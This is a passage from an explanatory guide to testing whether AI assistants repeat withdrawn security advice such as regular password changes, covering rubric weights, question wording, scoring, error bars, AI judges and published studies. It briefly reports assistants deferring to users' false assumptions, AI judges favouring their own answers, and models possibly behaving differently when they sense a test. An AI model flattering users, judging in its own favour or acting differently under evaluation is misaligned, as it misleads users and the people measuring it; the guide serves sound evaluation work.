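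That makes it easy for lists to grow. A wave of fake job offers gives a university a reason to add a warning, but when a standards body withdraws a password rule, there may be no attack or help desk call to prompt the university to remove it. When Neil and colleagues asked which topics the writers gave less priority, most had little to say. Four mentioned dropping advice about obsolete technology, but that wouldn't remove an outdated password rule, because people still use passwords. One university employee said somebody ought to check old pages for relevance, and called this "an area that we're not really that good at".

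Twenty of the 21 writers also consulted outside material, including NIST publications (nine writers) and the payment-card standard PCI DSS (eight). A writer who adapts PCI DSS for the general public could easily reintroduce its ninety-day rule, although Neil and colleagues did not trace individual tips to their sources.

Review by colleagues does not necessarily remove old advice either. Seventeen writers sent their drafts to senior staff, and seven said their legal department was involved, sometimes asking for additions as well as cuts. Six said working with others delayed publication. The sample is small and more than half freelance, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But the interviews plausibly explain how the web accumulated 374 recommendations, since writers regularly have reasons to add advice and few occasions to remove it.

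### Turning ratings into weights

A tester can use expert ratings to avoid treating every item on such a list as equally important. The method starts with a question, such as "How do I keep my online accounts safe?", and a rubric, which is a list of points that an answer should or should not contain. Each recommended step receives a weight. Here the weight is the percentage of experts in Ortloff and colleagues' survey who called the step very good advice. The score is then:

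**Score = total weight of the steps in the answer ÷ total weight of all the steps in the rubric**

The tester has to remove overlapping steps first. Experts rated unique passwords (55%) and password managers (56%) separately, but password managers exist mainly to make unique passwords practical. An answer mentioning both would score 111 points for what is largely one improvement, so the example below includes only the password manager.

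Outdated tips need a separate count instead of a point deduction because the surveys provide no sensible penalty for regular password changes. Ion and colleagues and Ortloff and colleagues did not ask experts to rate the practice, and the three experts who assessed its replacement in 2019 preferred the old rule. Any deduction would be the tester's own guess, but the resulting score would appear to come from experts.

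Suppose two assistants answer the question about online accounts. Both tell the user to change their passwords every 90 days and mention three of the five steps in the rubric.

| Step | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on automatic updates | 61 | Yes | Yes |
| Use a password manager | 56 | Yes | No |
| Use two-factor authentication | 44 | Yes | No |
| Use antivirus software | 23 | No | Yes |
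| Check what apps have permission to do | 12 | No | Yes |
| **Weighted score** | **196** | **161 (82%)** | **96 (49%)** |
| Outdated tips, counted separately | None | 1 | 1 |

By a simple count, both answers would score 60% for useful steps and have one outdated tip, but the weights distinguish them. Answer A wastes some of the user's time but still leads them to a password manager and two-factor authentication. In Answer B, the outdated tip is the only advice about passwords, so a user who follows it will do regular work and still miss the two steps that would protect their accounts most.

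The weights depend on the survey's wording, which asked experts for a single rating of both effectiveness and realism. A step that works well but is hard to set up may therefore score lower than its security benefit deserves. When Busse and colleagues asked some experts to rate the two qualities separately, the ratings differed for some advice, including two-factor authentication. An assistant can guide a user through setting up two-factor authentication, which might make it more realistic than the experts assumed, so its weight of 44 may be too low for this purpose.

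### Can experts who approve of nearly everything supply weights?

One objection to this method is that expert ratings may not distinguish important steps from trivial ones. Redmiles and colleagues found that experts considered 89% of recommendations effective and put 118 of them in the top five.

The 89% figure isn't conclusive, because an expert can think that two steps both help and still consider one far more important. Experts also distinguish much more clearly between pieces of advice when they all rate the same short list. In Ortloff and colleagues' survey, 61% called automatic updates very good advice, compared with 11% for clearing cookies and 7% for visiting only known websites. For clearing cookies, 62% chose one of the two lowest ratings. Experts' priorities also overlap somewhat across studies. Redmiles and colleagues' experts gave three recommendations first priority, and two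 of these, updating systems and using unique passwords, were also among experts' top three in the two earlier surveys.

The objection is much stronger against detailed rankings. The University of Maryland's *Priority Ranking of Advice by Experts (Computed with Matrix Factorization)* scores each recommendation in the Redmiles study, with lower numbers meaning higher priority. Matrix factorization estimates missing ratings from patterns in the ratings people did give, much as a film service predicts how someone would rate a film they haven't seen. This is reasonable when each expert has rated only part of the list, but it produces precise-looking numbers from sparse data.

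Some of those scores are hard to believe. "Update devices" scores 1.88, the second-highest priority on the list, while "Install latest OS updates" scores 4.09, although the two describe much the same action. Similarly, "Use anti-malware software" scores 1.91 and "Use antivirus" scores 3.27.

Differences of that size could reverse the example's result. Both answers include automatic updates, so the comparison depends on their other two steps. On the University of Maryland scale, Answer A's password manager (2.74) and two-factor authentication (2.62) add up to 5.36. Answer B's antivirus software (3.27) and care with permissions (3.1) add up to 6.37, so Answer A wins with the lower total. But if the tester matches Answer B's antivirus tip to the nearly identical label "Use anti-malware software" instead, Answer B's total falls to 5.01 and it wins.

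The same ranking includes the outdated advice the test is supposed to detect. "Change passwords often" scores 3.67, ahead of the latest operating system updates, and "Not change your passwords unless they become compromised" is near the bottom at 5.18. Using a combination of letters, numbers and special characters scores 2.64, almost the same as two-factor authentication, even though NIST had stopped recommending that services require such combinations. A tester should therefore use the revision record to decide which advice is outdated, and expert ratings only to decide how much the rest matters.

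Ratings from a shared list are more reliable, provided the tester doesn't give small gaps too much weight. In the example, Answer A's two distinctive steps have a combined weight of 100 and Answer B's have 35. The experts would have to be badly wrong, or very unrepresentative, for that order to reverse. The gap between password managers and two-factor authentication is only 12 points, or nine people out of 75. Ion and colleagues' experts rated the two almost equally, and the University of Maryland ranking has them in the opposite order. If two answers differed only in which of these steps they recommended, the tester should call it a tie.

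A tester can check the ranking by replacing the percentages with broad tiers. If updates, password managers and two-factor authentication each receive three points, and antivirus software and app permissions one each, Answer A scores 9 out of 11 (82%) and Answer B scores 5 out of 11 (45%). Answer A still ranks first, so the order doesn't depend on whether a password manager is worth exactly 56 points. If the tiers change the order, the tester should report that the ratings are too imprecise to rank the two assistants.

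## Writing the questions and scoring the answers

The revision record gives the current answer for each item, but the wording of the question also matters. People usually ask an assistant for tips or a written policy, and rarely for NIST's rule on password changes. The same assistant may give current advice for one request and old advice for another, so a tester should ask about each item in several forms and report the results for each form separately.

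### Five ways to ask about password changes

All five of these questions test the same item:

1. Open request: "How do I keep my online accounts safe?"
2. Policy request: "Write a one-page password policy for a 40-person architecture firm. We invoice by bank transfer."
3. Direct question: "Does NIST currently recommend making people change their passwords regularly?"
4. Loaded question: "I'm setting a reminder to change my passwords every 90 days, as experts recommend. Which accounts should I start with?"
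5. Forced choice: "Which is better advice for most people: (A) change your passwords every 90 days, or (B) keep a strong, unique password unless there is a sign that someone else has it?"

The open request is the closest to everyday use, and it shows what an assistant brings up without being asked. But many answers won't mention password changes at all, and those answers won't show whether the assistant left out the old tip because it has learned the revision or only because it listed five other tips first.

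The policy request tests whether the old rule ends up in a document that forty people would have to follow. It also fits the record well, because NIST wrote its rule for organisations. In the request, the firm invoices by bank transfer so that PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, doesn't apply. An outdated clause in the policy is a failure for the firm, but it is weaker evidence about what the model has learned, because the model may be copying the usual form of a password policy and might reject the same clause if asked about it.

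The direct question is a better test of whether the model has learned the revision. But the word "currently" hints that something has changed, and a model that guesses yes or no will be right about half the time. Asking when the advice changed and what replaced it makes a lucky guess easier to spot.

The loaded question tests whether an assistant will correct a user who already believes the old rule. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, asking about each in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence supporting the claim. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims on average across the five forms, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article.

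Those figures are for models available in December 2025 and cover false claims in general rather than withdrawn advice, but they show that the wording of a question can greatly change the result. An assistant that goes along with the 90-day reminder may know the current advice but be deferring to the user, so a bad result on the loaded question alone doesn't show that its knowledge is outdated.

The forced choice is the easiest form to score, but it shows the assistant the current advice. A model can succeed at multiple choice by picking the least incorrect option, as *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) points out. The options can also introduce a wrong idea that the model would not have raised itself. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) suggests this is one reason why multiple-choice and open-ended scores can differ. On its test of sycophancy,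 the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the two formats gave nearly the same result for GPT-5.2 but differed by more than 30 percentage points for two other models.

A tester can't assume a forced choice is always easier, either. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six medical cases in both multiple-choice and free-response form. In ten of the 42 comparisons, the model passed only in free response, and in six it passed only in multiple choice. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the format often reversed the ranking of the three small models it tested. So a comparison between two assistants is fair only if both answered questions in the same form. In the forced choice, the tester should also swap options A and B in half the runs, in case a model favours whichever comes first.

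### Sorting the answers

Each answer goes into one of five categories.

| Category | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Gives the current advice without the old practice | "Change your password if the company reports a breach." |
| Outdated | Recommends the withdrawn practice | "Change your passwords every three months." |
| Mixed | Gives both as if both held | "Change your passwords regularly, especially if they've been exposed." |
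| Silent | Does not address the item | "Use a password manager and turn on two-factor authentication." |
| Other | Refuses, asks a question back or makes no clear recommendation | "What kind of account is it?" |

The breach example is current because NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* still requires a change after a compromise. In the mixed example, "especially if they've been exposed" is good advice, but "regularly" isn't, and a user who follows the whole sentence will still change passwords on a schedule.

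Other answers are harder to classify. "Ninety days is too often, once a year is plenty" is outdated, because it only replaces one schedule with another. "Experts used to recommend changing passwords every 90 days, but they've stopped" is current, even though it contains the old rule. "Replace any weak or reused passwords today" is silent, because fixing a bad password once is not a schedule. "Review your passwords every year" could mean either checking them or changing them. The tester should write down how to score such cases before looking at the results, or the rules may come to favour whichever assistant the tester expects to win.

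Mixed answers need their own category because the way they are scored can change which model ranks first. *FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, a test of questions whose answers change over time, which can be scored in two ways. Relaxed scoring accepts some outdated information if the main answer is right, while strict scoring gives no credit to an answer with any invented or outdated detail. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 ranked first under relaxed scoring, with 66.9%, but ChatGPT ranked first under strict scoring, with 42.7%. A tester who counts mixed answers separately can calculate both scores.

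The loaded question needs one more score, for whether the assistant corrected the user. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes instructions that a tester could adapt. The scorer sees the question, the false assumption in it, the correct information and the assistant's answer. An answer scores 1 if it challenges the assumption, openly or by implication, and 0 if it treats the assumption as true. "Start with your email and your bank" would score 0, and it would also count as outdated, because it helps the user follow the 90-day schedule. The two scores can differ, because an assistant that rejects 90 days and suggests every six months has challenged the user but is still giving outdated advice.

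### Control items

If an assistant gives outdated answers on a fifth of the revised items, it may have a particular problem with withdrawn advice, or it may be unreliable about security in general. A tester can tell these apart by adding two kinds of control item and asking about them in the same five forms.

One kind of control question covers advice that has not changed, such as installing software updates. An assistant that treats every familiar tip as obsolete would do very well on the password question but fail these controls. A loaded version might be "Now that experts no longer recommend installing updates promptly, how long should I wait?" The right answer rejects the false assumption. The tester should also include loaded questions with true assumptions, such as "NIST has told organisations to stop requiring regular password changes, so what should we do instead?", to catch an assistant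 that rejects the assumption in every loaded question.

Results from Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that this risk is real. When they turned on reasoning in Qwen 3 8B, a small model, the share of false claims it rejected rose from 55% to 67%, but the share of true claims it agreed with fell from 77% to 70%. A test that left out true claims would have shown only the improvement.

The other kind of control is a myth, such as the one about private browsing. If an assistant repeats myths about as often as it repeats withdrawn rules, general inaccuracy is a likely explanation for both. If it rejects the myths but still recommends 90-day password changes, the problem is more likely specific to revised advice. The results for controls should appear beside the outdated share but not be counted in it, because an assistant can't give outdated advice on an item that nobody revised.

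### How much the numbers can show

Here is an example with invented numbers. A tester puts 20 revised items to an assistant as open requests and asks each one ten times, always in a new conversation. That gives 200 answers:

| Current | Outdated | Mixed | Silent | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 36 | 20 | 30 | 6 | 200 |

Outdated answers make up 36 ÷ 200 = 18% of the total, which is the chance that a user gets an outdated answer. The outdated share leaves out the mixed, silent and other answers, so it measures how often the assistant chose the old advice when it clearly chose a side. It is 36 ÷ (36 + 108) = 25%.

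The outdated share can be misleading when few answers give either the old or the current advice. If an assistant gave three outdated answers, one current answer and 196 that gave neither, its outdated share would be 75%, although a user would hardly ever see the old advice. The tester should therefore publish all the counts. Readers need the mixed count too, because treating the 20 mixed answers in the earlier example as outdated would raise the share from 25% to 34%.

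The next step is to work out how far the 18% might be off by chance. The usual measure is the standard error, and about 95% of the time the true figure should lie within roughly two standard errors of the result. If all 200 answers were independent, the standard error would be:

**√(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 200) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points**

But repeated answers to the same question aren't independent. An assistant that recommends regular password changes once will probably do so again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling such answers as if they were independent. In one reading test where many questions shared the same passage, allowing for the overlap made the standard error three times as large.

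The survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, shows how much information the repetition costs. If answers to the same item correlate at 0.6, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always match, then:

**Design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.6 = 6.4**

**Effective sample = 200 ÷ 6.4 = about 31 answers**

**Standard error = 2.7 × √6.4 = 6.9 percentage points**

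The plausible range for how often the assistant gives outdated advice is now about 4.5% to 31.5%.

The correlation of 0.6 is invented, but not extreme. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same items ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments gave only as much information as one or two independent ones. Giving advice is a different task from judging, so a tester should estimate the correlation from a small trial run.

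Asking more often hardly helps when the correlation is this high. The table keeps the 18% and the 0.6 and changes only the design.

| Items | Times asked | Answers | Effective sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 31 | 6.9 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 32 | 6.8 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 63 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 125 | 3.4 points |

Asking the same 20 items twice as often doubles the number of answers and lowers the standard error by a tenth of a point. Asking 100 items twice each keeps the number of answers the same and halves the standard error. Repeats are still useful because they show whether the assistant answers an item consistently, and they lower the standard error more when its answers vary more. In an example from Miller where answers to the same question varied a lot, asking twice instead of once cut the variance (the square of the standard error)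 by a third.

Finding 100 suitable items in security would be difficult, and even 20 may be hard to find, since so many changes in security advice rest on an open letter or a gradual shift in opinion. With 20 items, the 6.9 points is probably too low. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the usual error bars tend to be far too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and they provide free software for calculating better ones. *evalci* (2026) describes another free tool, which handles repeated answers to the same question.

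A small test is even less suited to ranking two assistants. Miller advises comparing them question by question, because both will tend to do worse on the same questions, and gives a formula for the smallest gap a test can detect. With that paper's illustrative values, a test of 20 questions asked ten times each would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the true gap were at least about 24 percentage points.

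The five forms of each question also overlap. A test with 100 questions would cover only 20 pieces of advice, so the tester should group answers by piece of advice, such as all those about password changes, when calculating an error bar for the whole test.

### When another model does the scoring

Asking twenty items in five forms, ten times each, produces 1,000 answers. With that many to score, many testers would use a language model, known as a judge, to compare each answer with a rubric. But the judge was trained on much the same web pages as the assistant. If it also treats regular password changes as good practice, it may pass the outdated answers that the test is meant to catch.

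An AI judge can rely on its own knowledge even when the tester supplies the right answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to mark answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. Each judge was supposed to follow the reference either way. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacements were random. The problem nearly disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own answer, which is good evidence that the judge's knowledge interfered with its marking.

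GPT-5 did much better in the same study and never lost more than three points, but *Task Matters* (2025) warns that the risk persists in stronger models, including GPT-5.2. However, a random wrong answer is a much harsher test than a real revision, especially a revision old enough for the judge to have learned it.

Better instructions help only partly. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference cut its loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

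Before scoring real answers, a tester can check whether the judge marks by the answer key or by its own standard. For each item, the tester writes one clearly current answer and one clearly outdated answer, and has the judge mark both against the correct key. The tester then reverses the key, so that it describes the old rule as current, and runs the judge again. If the judge doesn't reverse its verdicts, it isn't following the key, and a person should score that item instead.

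#### Writing the rubric

A person should write the rubric from the revision record, because models leave out a lot. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best automatic method recovered only 53.8% of the points in rubrics written by people. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which a missing point lets a factual error go unchecked. A password rubric that lists only good steps, such as using a password manager, would give full marks to an answer that recommends all of them but also says to change passwords every 90 days. The rubric therefore needs a point for what must not appear, which the tester can copy from the record's description of an outdated answer. A model asked to write the rubric might even list regular password changes as a merit, which would reward outdated answers and penalize current ones.

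The wording of each point matters too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a program could predict a judge's verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone, without seeing the answer. This doesn't prove that the wording caused the verdicts, since some points may be easier to meet. A tester can check by wording the same point in two ways and comparing the verdicts.

Checking for the old advice in a separate request is also safer. According to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a judge's verdict on one point can shift depending on which other points it is checking at the same time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps consistently, but with diminishing returns. Some of a judge's errors are random, and a vote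 can cancel those. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variation in two small models' scores came from the judge scoring the same answer differently each time. But if the judge treats the old rule as correct, it will make the same mistake on most runs and the majority verdict will be wrong.

#### Checking the judge against people

The tester should have people score a sample of the real answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Sathyanathan and colleagues did this with 400 answers and three human raters. On the 397 answers where at least two raters agreed, their judge scored 0.93 on F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

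A single figure like that can hide the errors that matter most here. If few answers are outdated, a judge can miss half of them and still agree with people nearly all the time. The tester therefore needs two figures: sensitivity, which is the proportion of truly outdated answers that the judge catches, and specificity, which is the proportion of all other answers that it correctly leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use them to correct the judge's result:

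**Corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose the 18% in the example came from an automated judge instead of a person. If the judge catches only half of the outdated answers and correctly clears 98% of the rest, the corrected rate of outdated advice is (0.18 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.50 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.16 ÷ 0.48, or 33%, almost twice the judge's figure.

The correction's accuracy depends on the human-scored sample. In one example from the same paper, narrowing the uncertainty to a ten-point range took about 200 human-scored answers, even with unlimited judge-scored ones. The sample also needs enough outdated answers to measure sensitivity, so the tester may have to deliberately include likely ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that corrections become unstable with small samples, and that using one sample to correct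 several models' results is risky. Each assistant should therefore have its own sample.

Human raters can make the same mistake as the judge, as three experts did when they assessed the newer password advice in 2019. Raters should work from the completed row in the revision record, not from memory. At least two people should score each answer separately, without knowing which assistant wrote it, and any disagreement is a reason to recheck the wording of the categories.

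### What to record

An assistant can change from one month to the next, so a result is of little use if nobody can tell what the tester tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union. It covers mainly tests of what models are able to do, but its advice on keeping records applies just as well here. For a test of outdated advice, the record should include:

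- the exact model version, the company that served it and the date of each answer
- whether web search was on and, if so, which pages the assistant cited
- the system prompt, or a note that the tester used the ordinary app and couldn't see it
- settings such as reasoning effort, and whether the assistant could remember earlier conversations
- the exact wording of every question, and the order of the options in a forced choice
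- every answer in full, with its category and who or what assigned it
- the version of the revision record and the rubric, and the judge's model, instructions and verdicts

The test needs two separate runs, one with search off to measure closed-book answers and one with search on. Results with search on also depend on what the search engine found that day, so repeating the test a month later may give a different result even if the model hasn't changed.

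Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, is best left alone. Turning it down makes answers more alike, but Miller shows that it can also shift the average score and make the differences between questions larger, so it may not make the test more precise. It would also test a version of the assistant that most people don't use.

The tester should first try the questions and the rubric on a few items, and keep those items out of the final results. Otherwise the tester can easily keep adjusting the wording until the numbers look right. The International Network also warns that models may behave differently when something in the question suggests a test. "How do I keep my online accounts safe?" is unlikely to suggest one, but the same question with an item number and a request to reply in a fixed format might.

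## What tests of security advice have found

As of December 2026, no published test of security advice appears to report what share of the advice is outdated, or to score withdrawn recommendations separately from other mistakes. Researchers have instead tested whether assistants reject myths and how good their answers are overall. The clearest evidence of outdated advice in those tests comes from 2024, when a team found old password rules in answers from OpenAI, Google and Meta models. Newer models score well overall, but some of their answers could still include the old rules without lowering the scores much.

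### Rejecting myths in 2023

For *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, Chen, Arunasalam and Celik searched about 400 academic papers and collected 122 false beliefs that the public holds about security and privacy. On March 14 and 15, 2023, they asked ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, about each one. Each prompt began with "I've heard of this claim" and ended with "Is it true?"

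The researchers asked the models about each misconception once, then four more times in the same words, then in four new wordings. The table gives the share of misconceptions each model endorsed.

| How they asked | Bard | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 26.2% | 16.4% |
| Five times in the same words | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| In five different wordings | 39.3% | 33.6% |

ChatGPT had a lower error rate in the first row because it declined to take a side on almost 10% of the claims, while Bard did so on fewer than 2%. ChatGPT correctly rejected slightly fewer of the myths, 70.5% compared with Bard's 72.1%.

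The rise in the second row comes partly from the scoring. Chen and colleagues counted a misconception as an error if the model endorsed it in any of five answers. These included the answer from the first test, so repetition could raise the error rate but not lower it. If a model has a 10% chance of endorsing a claim each time, it has a 41% chance of endorsing it at least once in five independent tries, but someone who asks once still faces a 10% risk. The second row therefore shows that answers to some questions vary by chance, not that answers get worse when people repeat a question.

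The last two rows are easier to compare because both use five answers per claim. New wordings raised Bard's errors by 11 misconceptions and ChatGPT's by 8, which is good evidence that wording mattered for these models.

The averages also depend heavily on the mix of topics. When asked about each misconception once, ChatGPT endorsed 6 of the 14 about law and regulation but only 1 of the 21 about malware and device security. A test with more legal questions would have given it a much worse average, even if its answers about device security had stayed the same.

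Chen and colleagues tested only myths, so their error rates don't measure how often assistants repeat outdated advice. The closest item, "Websites that use HTTPS are trustworthy", resembles the tip to look for the padlock.

Bard could already search the web in 2023, and it sometimes listed sources. The researchers read all 20 working links that it gave with wrong answers. A quarter led to pages with the correct information, which Bard had used only in part. A link to a good page is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

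### Old password rules in 2024

The 2024 answer recommending mixed character types and regular password changes comes from a much broader test. In *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 858 questions, largely from the FAQ pages of government agencies, universities, security companies and other organisations. They added 42 rewordings and put all 900 questions to GPT-4 without web search.

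Five researchers divided up the 900 answers and spent six months comparing them with authoritative sources. They rated 73% of the answers fully accurate, 68% thorough, 98% relevant and 83% direct, meaning the answer began by addressing the question. Only 415 answers met all four standards.

Very few answers were mostly wrong. The researchers put 1% in the lowest category for accuracy and 26% in the middle one, for partly correct answers. An answer with several good tips and one that experts have since withdrawn would probably land in the middle category, along with answers that had other small errors. So we can't tell from the 73% how often GPT-4 gave outdated advice.

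The researchers then grouped the errors they had found and checked whether Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 3 made them too. All three models gave outdated password advice, recommending mixed character types and regular changes. The team tagged 65 answers for problems with password guidance and another 15 for relying too much on HTTPS, the encrypted connection that the padlock icon represents. In one of those 15, Llama told a user who wanted to avoid phishing that HTTPS and a lock icon indicate a site that is "secure and legitimate".

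#### Why 65 answers is not a rate

The count of 65 doesn't give a reliable error rate because the three models weren't checked on the same questions. The researchers checked Gemini and Llama only on 172 questions that GPT had answered imperfectly. If Llama recommended regular password changes in reply to a question that GPT had answered well, the count leaves that answer out, so dividing 65 by the total number of answers could understate the problem. Dividing by only the checked answers would probably overstate how often Gemini and Llama went wrong, because a question that causes trouble for one model is more likely to cause trouble for another.

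The paper also doesn't report how many questions gave a model a chance to repeat the old password rules. Half of the 900 were about logins, but many of those concerned a particular product, such as how to install a certain password manager. Few people would expect the answer to a question like that to include advice on regular password changes.

Even if all 65 tagged answers were GPT-4's, its overall rate would be about 7% of 900 answers, assuming the researchers tagged every case. The rate could still have been far higher on the questions most relevant here, such as "What makes for a secure password?"

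#### How many of the 65 were outdated?

The tag covers more than outdated advice. Prakash and colleagues applied it to answers that failed to reflect research on passwords, and they describe those answers as outdated, incorrect or incomplete. They don't give separate counts for advice on regular password changes and advice on mixed character types.

Even the printed example is a mixed answer, so it wouldn't count towards the share of outdated answers. GPT-4 recommended updating passwords regularly, "especially if there's a chance that your password may have been exposed".

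The other half of the example, on character types, applies NIST's rule for organisations to individual users. This inference is reasonable, but a stricter scorer might not count the tip as a withdrawn recommendation. The 15 answers on HTTPS probably belong with the myths.

The most common problem with content was incorrect or incomplete instructions, which the researchers tagged in 169 answers. Gemini, for example, gave directions to a "Preferences" item that Safari's menu no longer had. Some of these instructions were probably correct once, while others may have been made up. Either way, they are errors about software and would need fixing even if expert advice never changed.

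#### One answer per question

Prakash and colleagues asked each question only once. Before that, they asked each model seven questions five times each and judged the answers mostly similar. They also tried ten questions in various wordings and again judged the answers mostly similar, which seems to conflict with what Chen and colleagues found in 2023.

The two results are compatible because the teams measured different things. Chen and colleagues looked for a change of position on a single claim, while Prakash and colleagues compared whole answers, which averaged about 335 words. Two answers of that length can be mostly similar even if only one recommends regular password changes. The single answers therefore show that the old rules were still appearing, but not how often.

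NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough* describes the team's follow-up study of advice for people facing abuse through technology, where correct instructions can still put someone in danger. The page proposes judging advice by asking "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?", and a needless password change is a fairly small failure by that standard.

### Higher scores in 2026

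Two larger studies from 2026 tested newer models, and both used AI judges to score the answers. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions about privacy, safety and security. The questions came from Reddit posts written between 2021 and 2024 and were reworded to protect the posters. Each model answered every question five times, giving 40,500 answers.

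Experts prepared a rubric for each question, sometimes starting from a draft by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each rubric listed items a good answer should include and statements it should avoid, each worth one to five points. The average score was 82%, and GPT 5.0 came first with 87%. But 14% of all answers scored below 65%. GPT 5.0 scored that low on 156 of its 2,250 answers, and Qwen 3, the weakest model, did so on 800.

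The figures for factual statements to avoid are more useful here than the averages, because a withdrawn recommendation would count as such a statement. The table shows the share of these statements that appeared in answers from older and newer versions of the models.

| Model family | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.0: 7% | 5.3: 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 4: 9% | 4.6: 8% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5: 9% | 3.1: 8% |
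| GLM | 4.6: 9% | 5.1: 8% |
| DeepSeek | 3.1: 11% | 3.2: 11% |
| Qwen | 3: 12% | 3.6 Plus: 7% |
| Grok | 4: 9% | 4.20: 13% |

Most model families barely changed, and Grok got worse. Overall scores followed a similar pattern, with changes between versions ranging from a three-point fall to a two-point rise, except for Qwen, which gained 16 points. Much of that gain came from better presentation. The rubrics listed faults of style and length, such as giving more information than the question called for. Qwen 3's answers had 86% of these faults, compared with 34% for Qwen 3.6 Plus.

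These results are a reason not to assume that a newer model gives more current advice. But they don't show that outdated advice persisted at the same rate, because the statements to avoid include every kind of factual error. A newer version could repeat fewer withdrawn rules but make more mistakes of other kinds, leaving the total unchanged.

Most of the bad answers that Meiklejohn and colleagues describe are unrelated to outdated guidance. When asked about removing spyware, most models gave technical instructions without mentioning that an abusive partner might notice the removal and become violent. One model told a user to email a company's vice-president about a lost account. Fixing such answers would raise a model's score but wouldn't affect whether it recommends regular password changes.

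The researchers also excluded posts about obsolete technology and questions that depended on a particular version of an app, partly so that the rubrics would stay correct for longer. That makes sense for a general test, but it removes some of the questions where a model's knowledge is most likely to be outdated.

#### Real questions, asked ten times

Kim and colleagues drew their 270 questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. AI judges scored every answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers treated an average of 7 or more over the ten answers to a question as good. They also used software to check whether those ten answers supported one another.

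| Model | Questions with a good average | Average score | Questions answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 98% | 8.67 | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 94% | 8.52 | 94.4% |
| Claude 4.7 | 91% | 8.47 | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 77% | 7.90 | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 47% | 6.71 | 97.4% |

The three commercial models, which scored highest, had web search on. Their scores are therefore a fair guide to what a user would get, but not to how the models would perform without search. An assistant might score well because it had learned NIST's current rule in training or because it found the rule online.

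Llama 4 had the lowest scores and the most consistent answers. Consistent advice can still be wrong, since a model that recommended regular password changes all ten times would count as perfectly consistent. However, Llama 4's low scores have several causes. It invented a Google Workspace feature, helped with some requests it should have refused, and once mistook "dox" (to publish someone's private details) for the antibiotic doxycycline.

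AI models also helped write the scoring criteria. GPT 5.5-pro and Claude 4.7 each drafted a checklist for every question, and two researchers reviewed and combined them. If the models and the researchers all overlooked an outdated rule, an answer that repeated it would not be marked down.

The scoring was also biased, because GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their own answers the highest average marks. The researchers therefore averaged their scores with those of a third judge, Claude 4.7. The bias could affect the order of the top three models, whose scores are close, but it can't explain Llama 4's position, because every judge put it last.

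#### Claude's two answers about HTTPS

The best-known contradiction in the study involves the HTTPS padlock. A user asked whether HTTPS means a site is safe and there is "nothing to worry about". In one answer, Claude 4.7 said that HTTPS guarantees an encrypted connection and a check that the site has the web address it claims. In another, it said that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10.

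The two answers are inconsistent on a technical detail, on which the first is more accurate, but neither gives outdated advice. In both, Claude told the user plainly that HTTPS does not make a site safe and warned that most phishing sites now use it. A tester scoring whether Claude corrected the user's false assumption would give both full marks.

Comparing these answers with Llama 3's advice from 2024 doesn't show that assistants have stopped recommending the padlock, because the questions were too different. The user in the 2026 example asked directly about HTTPS, whereas Llama 3 mentioned the lock icon in reply to a general question about phishing. Llama 3 might also have rejected the claim if someone had asked about it directly, and Claude 4.7 might still mention the padlock in a list of tips.

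### How old advice can survive a high score

Both 2026 studies give each answer one overall score, and a single outdated tip has little effect on it. *HelpBench* includes a full example of a 43-point rubric, for a question about deleting files securely. An answer can earn 25 points by including the right things and 18 by avoiding the wrong ones, so a blank answer would score 42%.

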